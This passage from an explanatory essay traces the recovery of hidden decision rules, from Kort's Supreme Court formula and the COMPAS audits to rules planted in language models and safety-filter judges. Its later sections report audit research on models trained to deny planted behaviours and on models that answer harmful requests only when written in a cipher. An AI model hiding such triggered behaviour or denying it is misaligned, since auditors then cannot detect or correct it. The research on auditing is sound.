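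Predictions on cases outside the original fourteen should have been a better test, but Fisher suspected that Kort had settled on his formula after trying simpler ones on the data. If the data included the test cases, Kort had used them to choose the formula, and they could no longer test it. Fisher also applied the weighting scheme in reverse and found that it misclassified at least two cases, not counting one whose classification was disputed. A scheme that gave every fact the same weight did equally well, so Kort's weights added nothing in that comparison, though the list of facts may still have been useful.

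Some of the weights would have remained unknown no matter how many cases there were. Four of the 26 facts described the seriousness of the punishment, and each case had exactly one of the four. Adding 1 to all four weights and raising the cut-off by 1 would therefore leave every prediction unchanged. Fisher recommended giving one of the four facts a weight of zero, so that the other three weights measured the difference from it. Any two facts that always appear together pose the same problem.

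### Facts taken from opinions

Another difficulty is that Kort took the facts from the justices' opinions, which they write after they have voted, to justify the result. If justices who want to overturn a conviction stress the defendant's youth and those who want to uphold it leave his age out, youth will predict a win for the defendant even if it influenced nobody, because the coded facts are partly a record of the outcome. An auditor who takes features from a language model's explanations of its own decisions runs the same risk.

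The coding also left room for judgment. Fisher couldn't see why Kort had recorded a jurisdictional issue in only one case when the Court had dismissed another for lack of jurisdiction. He could raise this objection because Kort had sent him the full list of facts for each case.

Five years later, S. Sidney Ulmer reported in *Quantitative Analysis of Judicial Processes* that researchers still had no agreed way to decide which facts were relevant, how many to use or how to select them. Kort had used between 19 and 26 facts across his analyses. Ulmer doubted that another researcher would arrive at the same list and suggested that a panel might choose the facts. A panel would help more if its members read the trial record and didn't know the result.

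One disputed list had 45 facts, including whether the case came from Alabama. The lawyer Frederick Wiener called this an insult to the state. Ulmer replied that whether it influenced the Court was an empirical question. It is, but a few dozen cases are hardly enough to answer it. Coming from Alabama could predict a win because the justices distrusted that state's courts, or because its appeals happened to involve more death sentences and less legal help. Among 45 facts, a few will also match the outcomes by chance.

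In *Reply to Fisher's Mathematical Analysis of Supreme Court Decisions*, Kort (1958) called his formula an approximation, neither perfect nor the only one possible, and said he had mainly wanted to show that the Court's decisions in this area contained measurable consistencies. He had not claimed that it would extend to other areas of constitutional law, only that "so far, it works". This answers the complaint that the weights were not unique, since many sets of weights can give the same predictions, but not the suspicion about the test cases. To address that, Kort needed rulings made after he chose the formula, and these came slowly. Moore v. Michigan, which both men cited, was decided in December 1957, nine months after his original paper.

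### From weights to combinations

Fisher also thought the justices almost certainly did not simply add up the facts, as Kort assumed. Being young and illiterate improves a defendant's chances, but it also makes the lack of a lawyer matter more, since such a defendant is less able to defend himself. Fisher saw little practical importance in this, because he had proved that, under a consistency condition, some weighted sum would predict the decisions perfectly. He found it hard to see what it could mean to call another formula the correct one.

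No guarantee of this kind can cover every sensible rule. Suppose the Court overturns a conviction if the defendant was young and had no lawyer when he pleaded, or if he was illiterate and faced the death penalty. It upholds the conviction if the only facts present are that he was young and illiterate, or that he had no lawyer and faced the death penalty. No weighted sum can reproduce all four outcomes. The two weights in each overturned case must add up to at least the cut-off, so the four weights together must total at least twice the cut-off. But the two weights in each upheld case must add up to less than the cut-off, so the same four weights must also total less than twice the cut-off.

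This contradiction appears only if the record contains all four kinds of case, or others that imply the same conflict. If any one of the four is missing, a weighted sum fits the other three. A perfect additive fit to a few cases therefore does not show that the Court had an additive rule.

Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not", can state combinations of facts directly. According to Kort, Reed Lawlor of Los Angeles had suggested using it for these cases by 1958. Kort's *Simultaneous Equations and Boolean Algebra in the Analysis of Judicial Decisions* appeared in *Jurimetrics*, a 1963 collection from Law and Contemporary Problems. By then Kort had replaced his original formula with a more complex method based on regression, which Ulmer feared would be less useful to practising lawyers.

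The two approaches can describe the same rule. In an invented example, youth has a weight of 3, the lack of a lawyer 2, a coerced plea 2 and a capital charge 1, and the defendant wins if the total reaches 5. As combinations, the rule is that he wins if he is young and had no lawyer, if he is young and his plea was coerced, or if he had no lawyer, his plea was coerced and the charge was capital. Weights of 5, 3, 3 and 2 with a cut-off of 8 produce the same three combinations. We can therefore work out the combinations from the decisions, but not whether youth counts three times or two and a half times as much as a capital charge.

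Boolean statements don't remove the shortage of cases, however. Twenty-six facts allow about 67 million combinations, and the Court had ruled on around thirty. If two winning defendants differ only in whether the charge was capital, the analyst can drop that fact from the combination, but such pairs are rare in real litigation. The analyst can settle many more combinations by assuming that an extra favourable fact never hurts a defendant. A win with six favourable facts then settles every combination that includes those six, which is about a million, or 1/64 of the total. The assumption is reasonable for these facts, but it comes from the analyst's idea of a sensible court, not from the record.

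### Additive models of human judges

Hoffman's work on clinical judgment is part of a tradition psychologists call policy capturing. Researchers fit a weighted sum to a person's ratings and treat the weights as a description of that person's policy. Unlike Kort, they can write new cases for that person to rate.

A good fit can still give the wrong description of a judge. Take a judge who scores each applicant by the weaker of two qualities, such as income and payment history, each on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a graded form of a conjunctive rule. If the two qualities are independent and evenly spread over the scale, the best-fitting regression is

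rating = −1/6 + (income + payment history)/2.

The regression accounts for 75% of the variance in the judge's ratings (1/24 out of 1/18). Its predictions correlate about 0.87 with the actual ratings, which many researchers would be happy with. Yet the regression lets a high score on one quality make up for a low score on the other. It gives 1/3 both to an applicant with 1 on income and 0 on payment history and to an applicant with 0.5 on each. The judge gives the first applicant 0 and the second 0.5.

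In real records the regression would probably look even better, because applicants with good incomes tend to have good payment histories. As with the breast tumours, the files contain few of the cases that would distinguish the two rules. Here those cases are applicants who are strong on one measure and weak on the other, and a researcher can easily invent them. Hillel Einhorn, in *The Use of Nonlinear, Noncompensatory Models in Decision Making* (1970), instead fitted formulas that approximate conjunctive and disjunctive rules alongside the usual weighted sum. This comparison is fairer than reporting only how well the sum fits, but it too depends on having cases in which the formulas disagree.

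Fisher remarked that appeals with an obvious answer are unlikely to reach the Supreme Court, so its record consists mostly of close calls, in which small differences in the facts can change the result. Even if the Court applied a perfectly stable rule, it would look erratic to anyone who saw only these hard cases.

### Nine votes and a change of rule

The Court decides cases by majority vote, and twenty-five justices served on it during the quarter century that Kort studied. He reported that these changes in membership had made no decisive difference to the pattern of decisions. Suppose all nine justices add up the facts in the same way but require different totals to overturn a conviction. The defendant then wins if his total reaches the fifth-lowest requirement, because that gives him five votes. The Court therefore follows an exact rule even though its members often disagree. If a new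 appointment changes the fifth-lowest requirement, the rule changes too, and a study that pools cases from before and after the appointment will find apparent contradictions.

Ulmer found evidence that individual justices were consistent. He ranked them by how often they supported civil liberties claims in each term from 1955 to 1961. The rankings were so similar from term to term that chance would produce such agreement less than once in a thousand times. The data also show how much a case could depend on which justices heard it. In cases about Communists or alleged subversives, Justice Douglas supported the individual in all 47 of his votes, while Justice Clark did so in 16 of 46.

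In Gideon v. Wainwright (1963), the Court unanimously overruled Betts in an opinion by Justice Black, who had dissented in Betts. States now had to provide a lawyer for any defendant who faced serious charges and could not afford one, even without special circumstances. The facts that Kort had weighted no longer decided who was entitled to a lawyer, though his rule may still have described the earlier decisions accurately.

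Most of the warnings that Betts might be overruled were not among the coded facts. Baade reports that twenty-two state attorneys general had asked for Betts to be overruled, and NACDL describes a steady movement in that direction, with fewer and fewer dissents. This trend is a reason not to pool cases from the whole period as if one rule had governed them, though it is easier to see now than it was in 1957.

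Baade also raised the possibility that the justices, impressed by the analysis of their decisions, might have adopted its criteria and applied them from then on. Its predictions would then have improved even if it had been wrong about how they decided the earlier cases.

### The search for the age effect in COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a risk score sold by Equivant, formerly Northpointe. Courts and prison authorities have used the scores, which run from 1 to 10, in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed a sentencing judge to consider the score even though the defendant could not examine how the company weighted its inputs.

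Outside researchers got their data from the news organisation ProPublica, which obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White defendants to get a higher score for general reoffending, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offences. Their regression grouped ages into three broad bands.

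In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work out how the score actually depended on age. The company's guide for practitioners describes the violence score as a weighted sum. Being older now or at first arrest lowers the score, while a history of violence or of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work and education, raise it. The guide writes each weight as the letter *w* and doesn't give its value.

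Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest scores at each age. The other inputs can only raise the score, so the lowest scores should belong to people whose scores depend almost entirely on age. For somebody just arrested for the first time, current age and age at first arrest are the same. If the published description is right, the lowest scores should therefore fall along a straight line as age increases. They found a curve instead, and concluded that the score did not seem to depend linearly on age, as the company had said it did.

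The curve is good evidence against a straight line, but a straight line could also produce it. The lowest score at each age shows the effect of age only if the data include someone of that age who has the minimum on everything else. Eighteen-year-olds have had little time to finish school or hold a steady job, so nearly all of them may get some points for work and education. Even their lowest scores would then overstate the effect of age, and a straight line would look like a curve that is steepest among the young. An outsider who can't see the work and education answers can't rule this out.

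The shape of the age effect mattered for the argument about race because Black defendants in the Florida data were younger on average. If the score falls quickly with age and the analyst uses only three age bands, people within each band still differ in age, and part of the age effect can appear in the regression as an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimated age curve from the score, then used criminal history to predict the remainder, with and without race. Adding race did not noticeably improve the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history, an explanation the data allow but do not prove.

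### Long records and low scores

Rudin and colleagues also found many people with long criminal histories and low risk scores. An additive score may produce some of these results by design, since a person's age can offset past offences. But some of the records were serious enough that the researchers suspected something had gone wrong. The formula might treat certain offences in an unexpected way, the missing inputs might have lowered the score, or the software might have correctly scored wrong answers that someone had entered on the form.

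The criminal histories could also be wrong. ProPublica had matched scores to court records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%. At that rate, about 260 of 7,000 people would have the wrong record attached to their score. Not all of them would have a long record and a low score, but a few dozen who did could fill a list of puzzling cases. An auditor who selects the most surprising cases will find errors more often than they occur in the data as a whole.

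Rebecca Wexler's *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was denied parole despite an excellent record of rehabilitation. He found a wrong answer on his COMPAS form, but he couldn't show how much it had affected his score because the weights were secret.

Two of the company's researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied to Rudin and colleagues in *Setting the Record Straight* (2020). They objected to how critics had described COMPAS, which assesses a person's needs as well as the risk of reoffending. The company had already responded in 2018 to other researchers who wrote that COMPAS used 137 features. It said that most of the 137 questions concerned needs, such as treatment or housing, and that the risk assessment had only six inputs.

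If that is right, there are far fewer possible hidden rules to consider than it first appeared. Dozens of unseen answers about family and friends can't explain a low risk score if they aren't used to calculate it. Mistakes in the inputs, or different ways of counting past offences, become more plausible explanations. But a list of inputs doesn't show how the software combines them or what it received for any particular person.

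The study that prompted the 2018 statement was *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), in which Dressel and Farid predicted reoffending from just two features, age and number of previous convictions. Their model was right about 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS. This shows that a simple rule can predict reoffending as well as COMPAS does. It doesn't show that COMPAS follows that rule, though the study is sometimes taken as evidence that COMPAS is simple. Two methods with these accuracies could disagree about as many as 68% of the defendants if they never made a mistake about the same person. To measure fidelity, the researchers would have had to compare the two sets of predictions.

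Other researchers have since found faults in the Florida data. Barenstein, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), showed that ProPublica had wrongly kept some reoffenders in its sample, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake affects claims about accuracy but not the age curve, which depends only on ages and scores. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, warned that data sets of this kind contain measurement errors and biases that researchers often ignore when testing algorithms.

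An agency with access to the software could determine how age affects the score by entering the same invented person 43 times, once for each age from 18 to 60, with no previous arrests and all other answers identical. To explain a low score for someone with a long record, it would also need that person's original completed form, because an invented person can't reveal a typing error in a real person's answers. Rodríguez had his original form, but he also needed a second run with the corrected answer and had no way to get one. In the right-to-counsel cases, nobody could have the Court decide again on different facts, and after 1963 it no longer applied the rule that Kort had tried to recover.

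## Rules planted in language models as a test

Kort and the COMPAS researchers proposed rules that nobody could check against the real ones. A researcher can test an extraction method by planting a rule in a model, running the method as if the rule were unknown, and comparing the result with the planted rule. Sovrano did this with five language models, all from 2024 or earlier: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and two sizes of Llama 3.1 from Meta.

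### Topics, scores and instructions

The models had to explain topics connected with climate action, health or gender equality. Each model generated its own topics, from 4,179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10,544 for the smaller Llama. It then scored each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 features, based on its estimate of how web texts discuss the topic. The features were conceptual density, technical complication, commonality (how familiar the topic is), social controversy, unambiguity, variation between regions, variation over time, interdisciplinarity, positivity, negativity and neutrality.

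Sovrano also reduced each answer to seven numbers. Four came from tools outside the audited model: the length in characters, the Gunning fog readability index, and sentiment and subjectivity scores from two classifiers. For the other three, the audited model, running without the planted instructions, rated the answers for slanted framing, information overload and oversimplification. The extraction methods received only the table of numbers, not the text.

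The planted rules were three sets of instructions. The simplest required a single sentence if the topic's commonality was 4 or lower, and several paragraphs if it was 5. The second set had a conjunctive rule, which required several paragraphs if commonality was at most 2 and positivity at least 3. This set also required a subjective, negative tone if positivity was at least 4. The third set kept both rules and added convoluted wording for topics with an interdisciplinarity score of 1, 3 or 5. Sovrano calls this set non-convex because the scores that trigger the wording don't form an unbroken range.

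He counted every pairing of a trigger with an output measure it should affect. There were 14 pairs (3 single-condition, 5 conjunctive and 6 non-convex), which gave 70 tests across the five models. One instruction can affect several measures at once, so the tests are not independent. Some of the "non-convex" pairs are also easier than the label implies. The length and tone rules in that set are the same conjunctions as before, and readability is the only measure from outside tools that depends on the alternating scores.

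### How RuleFit turns trees into rules

Flip-and-vote queries don't work well here because nobody can make a topic more common without changing its other ten scores. The methods therefore have to learn from the table.

RuleFit, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, starts with gradient-boosted trees, the same kind of model ProxySPEX uses. Each tree splits the topics by one score at a time, and each path through a tree becomes a candidate rule. For example, the planted conjunctive rule for length would be a path that first selects topics with a commonality of at most 2 and then, among those, topics with a positivity of at least 3.

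Several hundred trees produce a very large number of candidates, most of them useless. RuleFit gives each candidate a column in a new table, with a 1 for every topic that meets its conditions and a 0 for the rest. It then predicts the output measure as a weighted sum of these columns, choosing the coefficients *w* that minimise

½‖*v* − *Xw*‖² + α Σ|*w*ⱼ|.

Here *v* is the list of outputs and *X* is the table of zeros and ones. The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second penalises every nonzero coefficient. This regression, called the lasso, sets most coefficients to exactly zero. RuleFit returns the remaining rules, ranked by importance.

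### Shapley values and RuleSHAP

RuleFit can miss a conjunctive rule if its trees split on the wrong features. RuleSHAP, Sovrano's modification, uses Shapley values to direct the trees towards features that matter.

The economist Lloyd Shapley devised these values in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the participants. For the lender's three-condition rule, the calculation starts with an applicant who has none of the features and adds them one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the decision when it is added. The decision changes from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three required features is added. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each has a value of 1/3. Irrelevant features get 0. SHAP is a family of methods for estimating these values when there are too many orders to try them all.

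If the lender accepted anyone with at least one of the three features, the first one added would change the decision. Each feature comes first in a third of the orders, so each Shapley value would again be 1/3. Shapley values can therefore identify the relevant features without showing whether the rule requires all of them or at least one, and RuleSHAP still needs trees to find the combination.

RuleSHAP calculates Shapley values for every topic. For each feature, it adds the average size of the values to their standard deviation, so that a feature that matters a lot for only a few topics still counts. It then converts the results to shares that sum to 1.

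RuleSHAP uses the shares when growing the trees and again in the lasso. At each level of a tree, it draws about one candidate feature, with a probability proportional to that feature's share. In the lasso, it divides the penalty on each rule by the average share of the features in that rule. A rule whose features have an average share of 0.3 therefore gets a third of the penalty of one whose features average 0.1.

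RuleSHAP also ranks the surviving rules by the size of their coefficients alone. RuleFit gives less weight to rules that apply to very few topics or to nearly all of them, so a rule that covers 1% of topics counts less than a third as much as one with the same coefficient that covers half. This weighting puts RuleFit at a disadvantage when the hidden rule is rare.

Estimating Shapley values requires outputs for topics with altered scores, but such topics can't be created on demand. Sovrano instead uses the nearest real topic in the table, so the range of score combinations in the table limits how accurate the estimates can be.

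### Exact recovery

Under the strictest criterion, the method must find the planted rule itself, with the right output measure and features and equivalent thresholds. Each test scores 1 point if the correct rule comes first in the list, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of these scores. MRR@1 is the share of tests in which the correct rule came first. The table converts the shares into counts.

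| Planted trigger | Tests | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single condition | 15 | 6 (0.40) | 10 (0.67) |
| Conjunctive | 25 | 8 (0.32) | 18 (0.72) |
| Non-convex | 30 | 8 (0.27) | 12 (0.40) |
| All | 70 | 22 (0.314) | 40 (0.571) |

RuleSHAP's largest gain was on conjunctive rules, where it recovered more than twice as many as RuleFit. Single decision trees recovered none of these. RuleSHAP scored lower on single conditions than on conjunctions, but the difference probably means little, since one more success among the 15 tests would have reversed the order.

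Most of the improvement comes from the way RuleSHAP grows its trees. Sovrano ran versions with parts of the method removed. Without Shapley shares in either the trees or the lasso, the correct rule ranked first in 13 of the 70 tests, fewer than with RuleFit. Using the shares only in the lasso also gave 13, while using them only in the trees gave 33. The lasso seems unable to rank a rule first if the trees never produce it, or produce it only among many similar ones.

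RuleSHAP's lead over RuleFit is much smaller on the measures from outside tools. On length, readability and subjectivity, RuleSHAP put the correct rule first in 22 of 30 tests and RuleFit in 17. On the audited models' own ratings, RuleSHAP did so in 18 of 40 tests and RuleFit in 5. So 13 of RuleSHAP's 18 extra recoveries come from the models' own ratings, which Sovrano treats as supplementary because a model that grades its own answers may be biased.

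The readability results also leave unclear what counted as an exact match. A path through a tree can only restrict a score to one unbroken range, so no single rule can select 1, 3 and 5 without also selecting 2 and 4. Yet for GPT-4o, RuleSHAP got full marks on all the outside measures, including readability. Either a rule counted as a match when it captured only part of the condition, or GPT-4o's topics did not include all five scores.

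An auditor also has to sort through the other rules these methods return. Across all the tests, RuleSHAP returned between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, and RuleFit between 1,096 and 2,489. Sometimes the correct rule stands out. For the length of GPT-4o's answers under the last set of instructions, the planted conjunction had a coefficient of about 2,006, and the next rule had 111. But in 30 of the 70 tests the top rule was not the planted one, and an auditor who didn't already know the planted rules wouldn't know which tests those were.

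### Picking out the same topics

A recovered rule may have the wrong threshold and still select nearly the same topics as the planted one. To give credit for this, Sovrano also measured functional fidelity, which is the Matthews correlation coefficient between the topics that the top-ranked rule selects and those that triggered the planted instruction. It is 1 if the two sets are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Of the two lender surrogates that tied on plain agreement, the one that rejects everybody gets no credit, and the one with two of the three conditions scores 0.65.

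On this measure the two methods were almost equal, with a median of 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. When a topic counted as selected if any of the top three rules applied to it, the medians were 0.80 and 0.78. Most of the rules that failed the exact test had the right output measure and direction of effect but at least one wrong feature or threshold.

The right measure depends on the purpose of the audit. RuleSHAP offers almost no advantage for predicting which topics from the same source will get the altered answers. Exact recovery matters more when an auditor has to state the rule, or wants to predict decisions on cases where features that usually occur together do not, such as an applicant in the loan audit with a high income but no permanent job.

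### Why a real audit would be harder

Sovrano planted conditions on the same 11 features that the extraction methods searched, with thresholds that trees could easily express. The correct rule was therefore always among those the methods could produce, except for the alternating scores. A real model might shorten its answers when a topic mentions a particular country, a rule that no combination of the 11 scores could express. Sovrano acknowledges that such methods need a list of features chosen in advance.

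The experiment also removed measurement error from the features. It used the same stored scores to choose which instruction to plant and later to recover it, so an odd score for commonality did not hinder recovery. In a real audit, the scores would only approximate whatever property the model responds to. When Sovrano had 80 topics rescored with reworded prompts, the scores matched exactly in 87.5% of cases, but the average rank correlation between versions was only 0.70.

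The models answered at temperature zero, so their answers contained little noise. Sovrano warns that higher temperatures can make smaller models drift from their instructions. The results therefore don't show how well the method would work with a noise rate close to the 10% in the constructed loan audit.

The model never evaluated the planted rule, which is the most important difference from a real audit. A separate program looked up the topic's scores, checked the condition and added the matching instruction to the prompt. The model received only the instruction, such as a request to write one sentence or several paragraphs. RuleSHAP recovered the program's rule from its effects on the model's answers, which is useful if an operator has added hidden instructions to a model's prompts. The result is weaker evidence about rules that a model has learned, which may lack sharp thresholds or compete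 with other learned tendencies.

Some planted rules may also have had too little effect for any method to find. Sovrano measured the link between commonality and answer length with distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and also detects nonlinear relationships. Under the simplest instructions, the correlation ranged from 0.15 for the smaller Llama to 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. When it is as low as 0.15, a failure to recover the rule may be due more to how the model followed the instruction, or how little its scores varied, than to the extraction method.

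Sovrano then ran RuleSHAP on the models without any planted rules. It found, for example, that GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama wrote prose that was harder to read when the topic was controversial. On average, the main effects for the smaller Llama kept the same direction on 97% of new topics, so they were probably not accidents of the sample, though this doesn't show that the rules are complete.

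Sovrano also used one of these rules to steer the same model. The rule selected 173 topics on which the model's answers tended to be subjective, and an instruction to write objectively cut their average subjectivity score from 0.53 to 0.15. The instruction would probably lower the score on most topics, though, and Sovrano applied it only to those the rule had selected. The result therefore shows that the instruction works, but it does not show that the rule describes why the answers were subjective.

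### Preferences planted by training

Researchers can put a rule into the model itself by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, then tried to recover the rule in an unusual way, by asking the model for it.

The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five random numbers between −100 and 100 as weights for the attributes. The character always chose the option with the larger weighted sum of attribute values. The researchers showed the models 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, but never the weights. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was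 as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so the models could not use common sense to guess his preferences.

The researchers then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression, a method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much each attribute mattered in practice. These estimates correlated 0.84 with the planted numbers for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, where the models could not see their own choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. They asked ten times per character and averaged the replies.

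GPT-4o's reported numbers had a correlation of 0.54 with the estimates from its choices, and GPT-4o mini's had a correlation of 0.50. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same estimates. The fine-tuned models' reports must therefore contain something they learned from the examples. The reports are still rough. If both sets of numbers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 would mean getting the direction of a preference wrong for about one attribute in three.

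Training made the models' reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct numbers for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences that the researchers had not planted. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The researchers cite about 0.80 as the best result for people describing their own choices.

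The design can't show how a model would report a conjunctive rule, because every planted rule was additive. The question also presupposed an additive rule, since it named the five attributes and asked for a number for each. The judge described earlier, who scores applicants by the weaker of two qualities, could truthfully report that both matter equally, but that report wouldn't reveal the rule, just as the regression didn't.

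Because the question names the attributes, the model's answer also cannot reveal a feature that the auditor had not thought of, which would be the most valuable use of self-report. An auditor who already has the right features and can query the model can estimate their importance from its choices, as the researchers did.

It is also unclear where the models' reports come from. Plunkett and colleagues note that training on the choices might have taught the models to give matching descriptions as a side effect, without examining how they decide. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt, but repeat that the reports may come from stored knowledge. This matters to an auditor because later training could change a model's choices without changing its description of them.

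### Replications and failures in 2026

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports a replication on Qwen3, a family of models whose weights are public. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 100 characters with five attributes each. At every size, the preferences in the model's choices correlated at about 0.9 with the planted ones. Only the largest model began to report the new preferences accurately. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports ended up negatively correlated with the choices, which the researchers could not explain.

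Even the largest model learned to choose long before it learned to report. In a version with adjusted training settings, the correlation for choices was 0.82 after 1,000 training steps, but the reports correlated only 0.25 with the choices. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. An auditor who saw only that the choices were accurate could not have told these two stages apart. A check on Google's Gemma 4 again used additive rules. The 31-billion-parameter model learned to report accurately, without the same delay, but the smaller model did not.

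In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on recipes in which a program had replaced garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. This planted rule was closer to a conjunction, since a recipe complied only if it left out all five. After training, the model's ingredient lists complied for about 90% of test dishes, up from 4%. But when asked which usual ingredients it would avoid, the model named an average of only 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training.

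The untrained model had no such rule, so its 0.48 reflects familiarity with recipes. The score may have fallen after training because the model became less likely to produce the banned words in any context. A model that avoids writing "butter" will have trouble listing butter as something it avoids. When asked what a professional chef would use, the model named at least one of the five ingredients in 36% of answers, down from 93% before training. Adding 20 training examples that named all five ingredients did not restore the reports.

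Agarwal also found that the model's statements about which ingredients it would use matched its recipes 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient. This suggests that a model can predict single decisions without being able to state the rule behind them. However, the 87.8% figure may be unreliable, because the model avoided garlic in only 19% of cases in the data for this test, which is hard to reconcile with leaving out all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes.

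Models have done worse at reporting their current internal state. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the activations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no more accurate than guessing, but simple classifiers reading the activations detected the change with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in two tests. A model fine-tuned for the task answered almost perfectly. Detecting an altered activation differs from stating a decision rule, but in both cases a model can hold information that its answers don't convey.

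An auditor may be able to train models to report more. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour. Some followed a one-line rule, such as always choosing the cheapest home, and others misbehaved only under a particular trigger. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of additional weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour. Their prompts could be more open than the question about Macbeth's flats, such as asking whether the model had any unusual characteristics.

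The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that they had been trained to deny. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 59% of attempts with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

The grading instructions accept a guess that names the right category of behaviour even if the details are wrong, which is a much more generous standard than exact recovery. For example, "I have issues with response length" counts as correct for a model that writes overly long answers. A grader who followed these instructions might accept one condition of a conjunctive rule as the whole rule. The adapter also tends to report behaviours from its training in models that have none of them.

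The adapter's reports can also leave out the condition that triggers a behavior, which an auditor most needs to know. Shenoy and colleagues made nine models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher but otherwise behaved normally. The reports identified the models' willingness to answer harmful requests in 57.8% of attempts but never mentioned the cipher. An auditor who then tested the models with harmful requests in plain English would have seen them behave normally and might have dismissed a correct report as a false alarm.

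## Safety filters and legal models with no known rule

Sovrano could check RuleSHAP's answers because he had written the rules himself. A safety filter is a language model that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless, and whatever rule it follows comes from its training. Researchers who try to state that rule have no written rule to check their version against, so they usually report how often it agrees with the filter.

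### From single verdicts to a list of rules

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents two algorithms for recovering rules from an LLM judge's verdicts. CLoVE explains one verdict at a time, and GloVE then merges the explanations into rules.

In one example, CLoVE explains why a filter wrongly labelled a question harmful. The user had asked how to cut the heads off some fish they were cooking. A separate language model first lists concepts that would support each possible verdict. LIME, the word-scoring method used as SPEX's baseline, then finds the words that pushed the filter towards each verdict. Here "cut off" counted towards harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" towards harmless. Finally, a language model checks whether these words support each concept, and CLoVE drops the concepts that fail. The remaining explanation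 is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

The concepts are another model's guesses about why the filter reached its verdict. "Distressing imagery" passes the check if "cut off" seems to support it, even if the filter doesn't respond to distressing imagery. Gajcin and colleagues say the concepts are verified as sufficient to flip the verdict. However, testing that would mean rewriting the text without a concept and running the filter again, which CLoVE never does.

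GloVE starts by linking the concepts that appeared on opposite sides of the same explanation. It then groups concepts with similar meanings, such as "cutting off heads" and "stabbing". A language model proposes several labels for each group, and a program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each label is to follow from each concept. GloVE picks the label that follows from the most concepts, merges those concepts into it, keeps their links, and repeats this with the next group.

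The researchers prove that merging preserves the links and that the final labels keep a minimum probability, given the original concepts. This minimum shrinks with every round. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, ten rounds multiply it by 0.35. Both proofs concern how well the summary matches the individual explanations, so they don't guarantee that the explanations are correct.

### Applying a rule to a text

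If a concept is still linked to others at the end, it gives a rule of the form "harmful IF one concept DESPITE others". If it has no links, the rule is "harmful IF one concept". The longer form applies when the first concept and at least one of the others are present. An invented example is "harmful IF instructions for violence DESPITE everyday setting, fictional setting". This rule labels the question "How do I behead the chickens on my farm?" harmful because it contains instructions for violence and an everyday setting.

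"How do I stab somebody?" has neither setting, so the rule doesn't apply, even though the request is more dangerous. Another rule has to catch it. In practice, "DESPITE" adds a requirement, which somebody reading the list would probably not expect because the word sounds like a concession.

The list might also contain the reverse rule, "harmless IF everyday setting DESPITE instructions for violence". Both rules would then apply to the question about chickens and give opposite answers. Together they show only that the filter has labeled texts of this kind both ways. Predicting its next label also requires a way to decide which rule prevails.

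Deciding whether a concept is present takes judgment too. A rule such as "harmful IF malicious intent" is short, but applying it depends mostly on judging whether there is malicious intent. If a language model makes that judgment, much of the rule's agreement with the filter may come from the model's own idea of harm.

The rules can still give a developer something to test. In another of the researchers' examples, a filter labels "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" harmful because it mentions a weapon, even though it also mentions a video game. This suggests that the filter's definition of harm is too broad and could be narrowed to exempt fiction. The developer can check this by submitting the same requests with and without mentioning a game.

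### Agreement with Granite Guardian and Llama Guard

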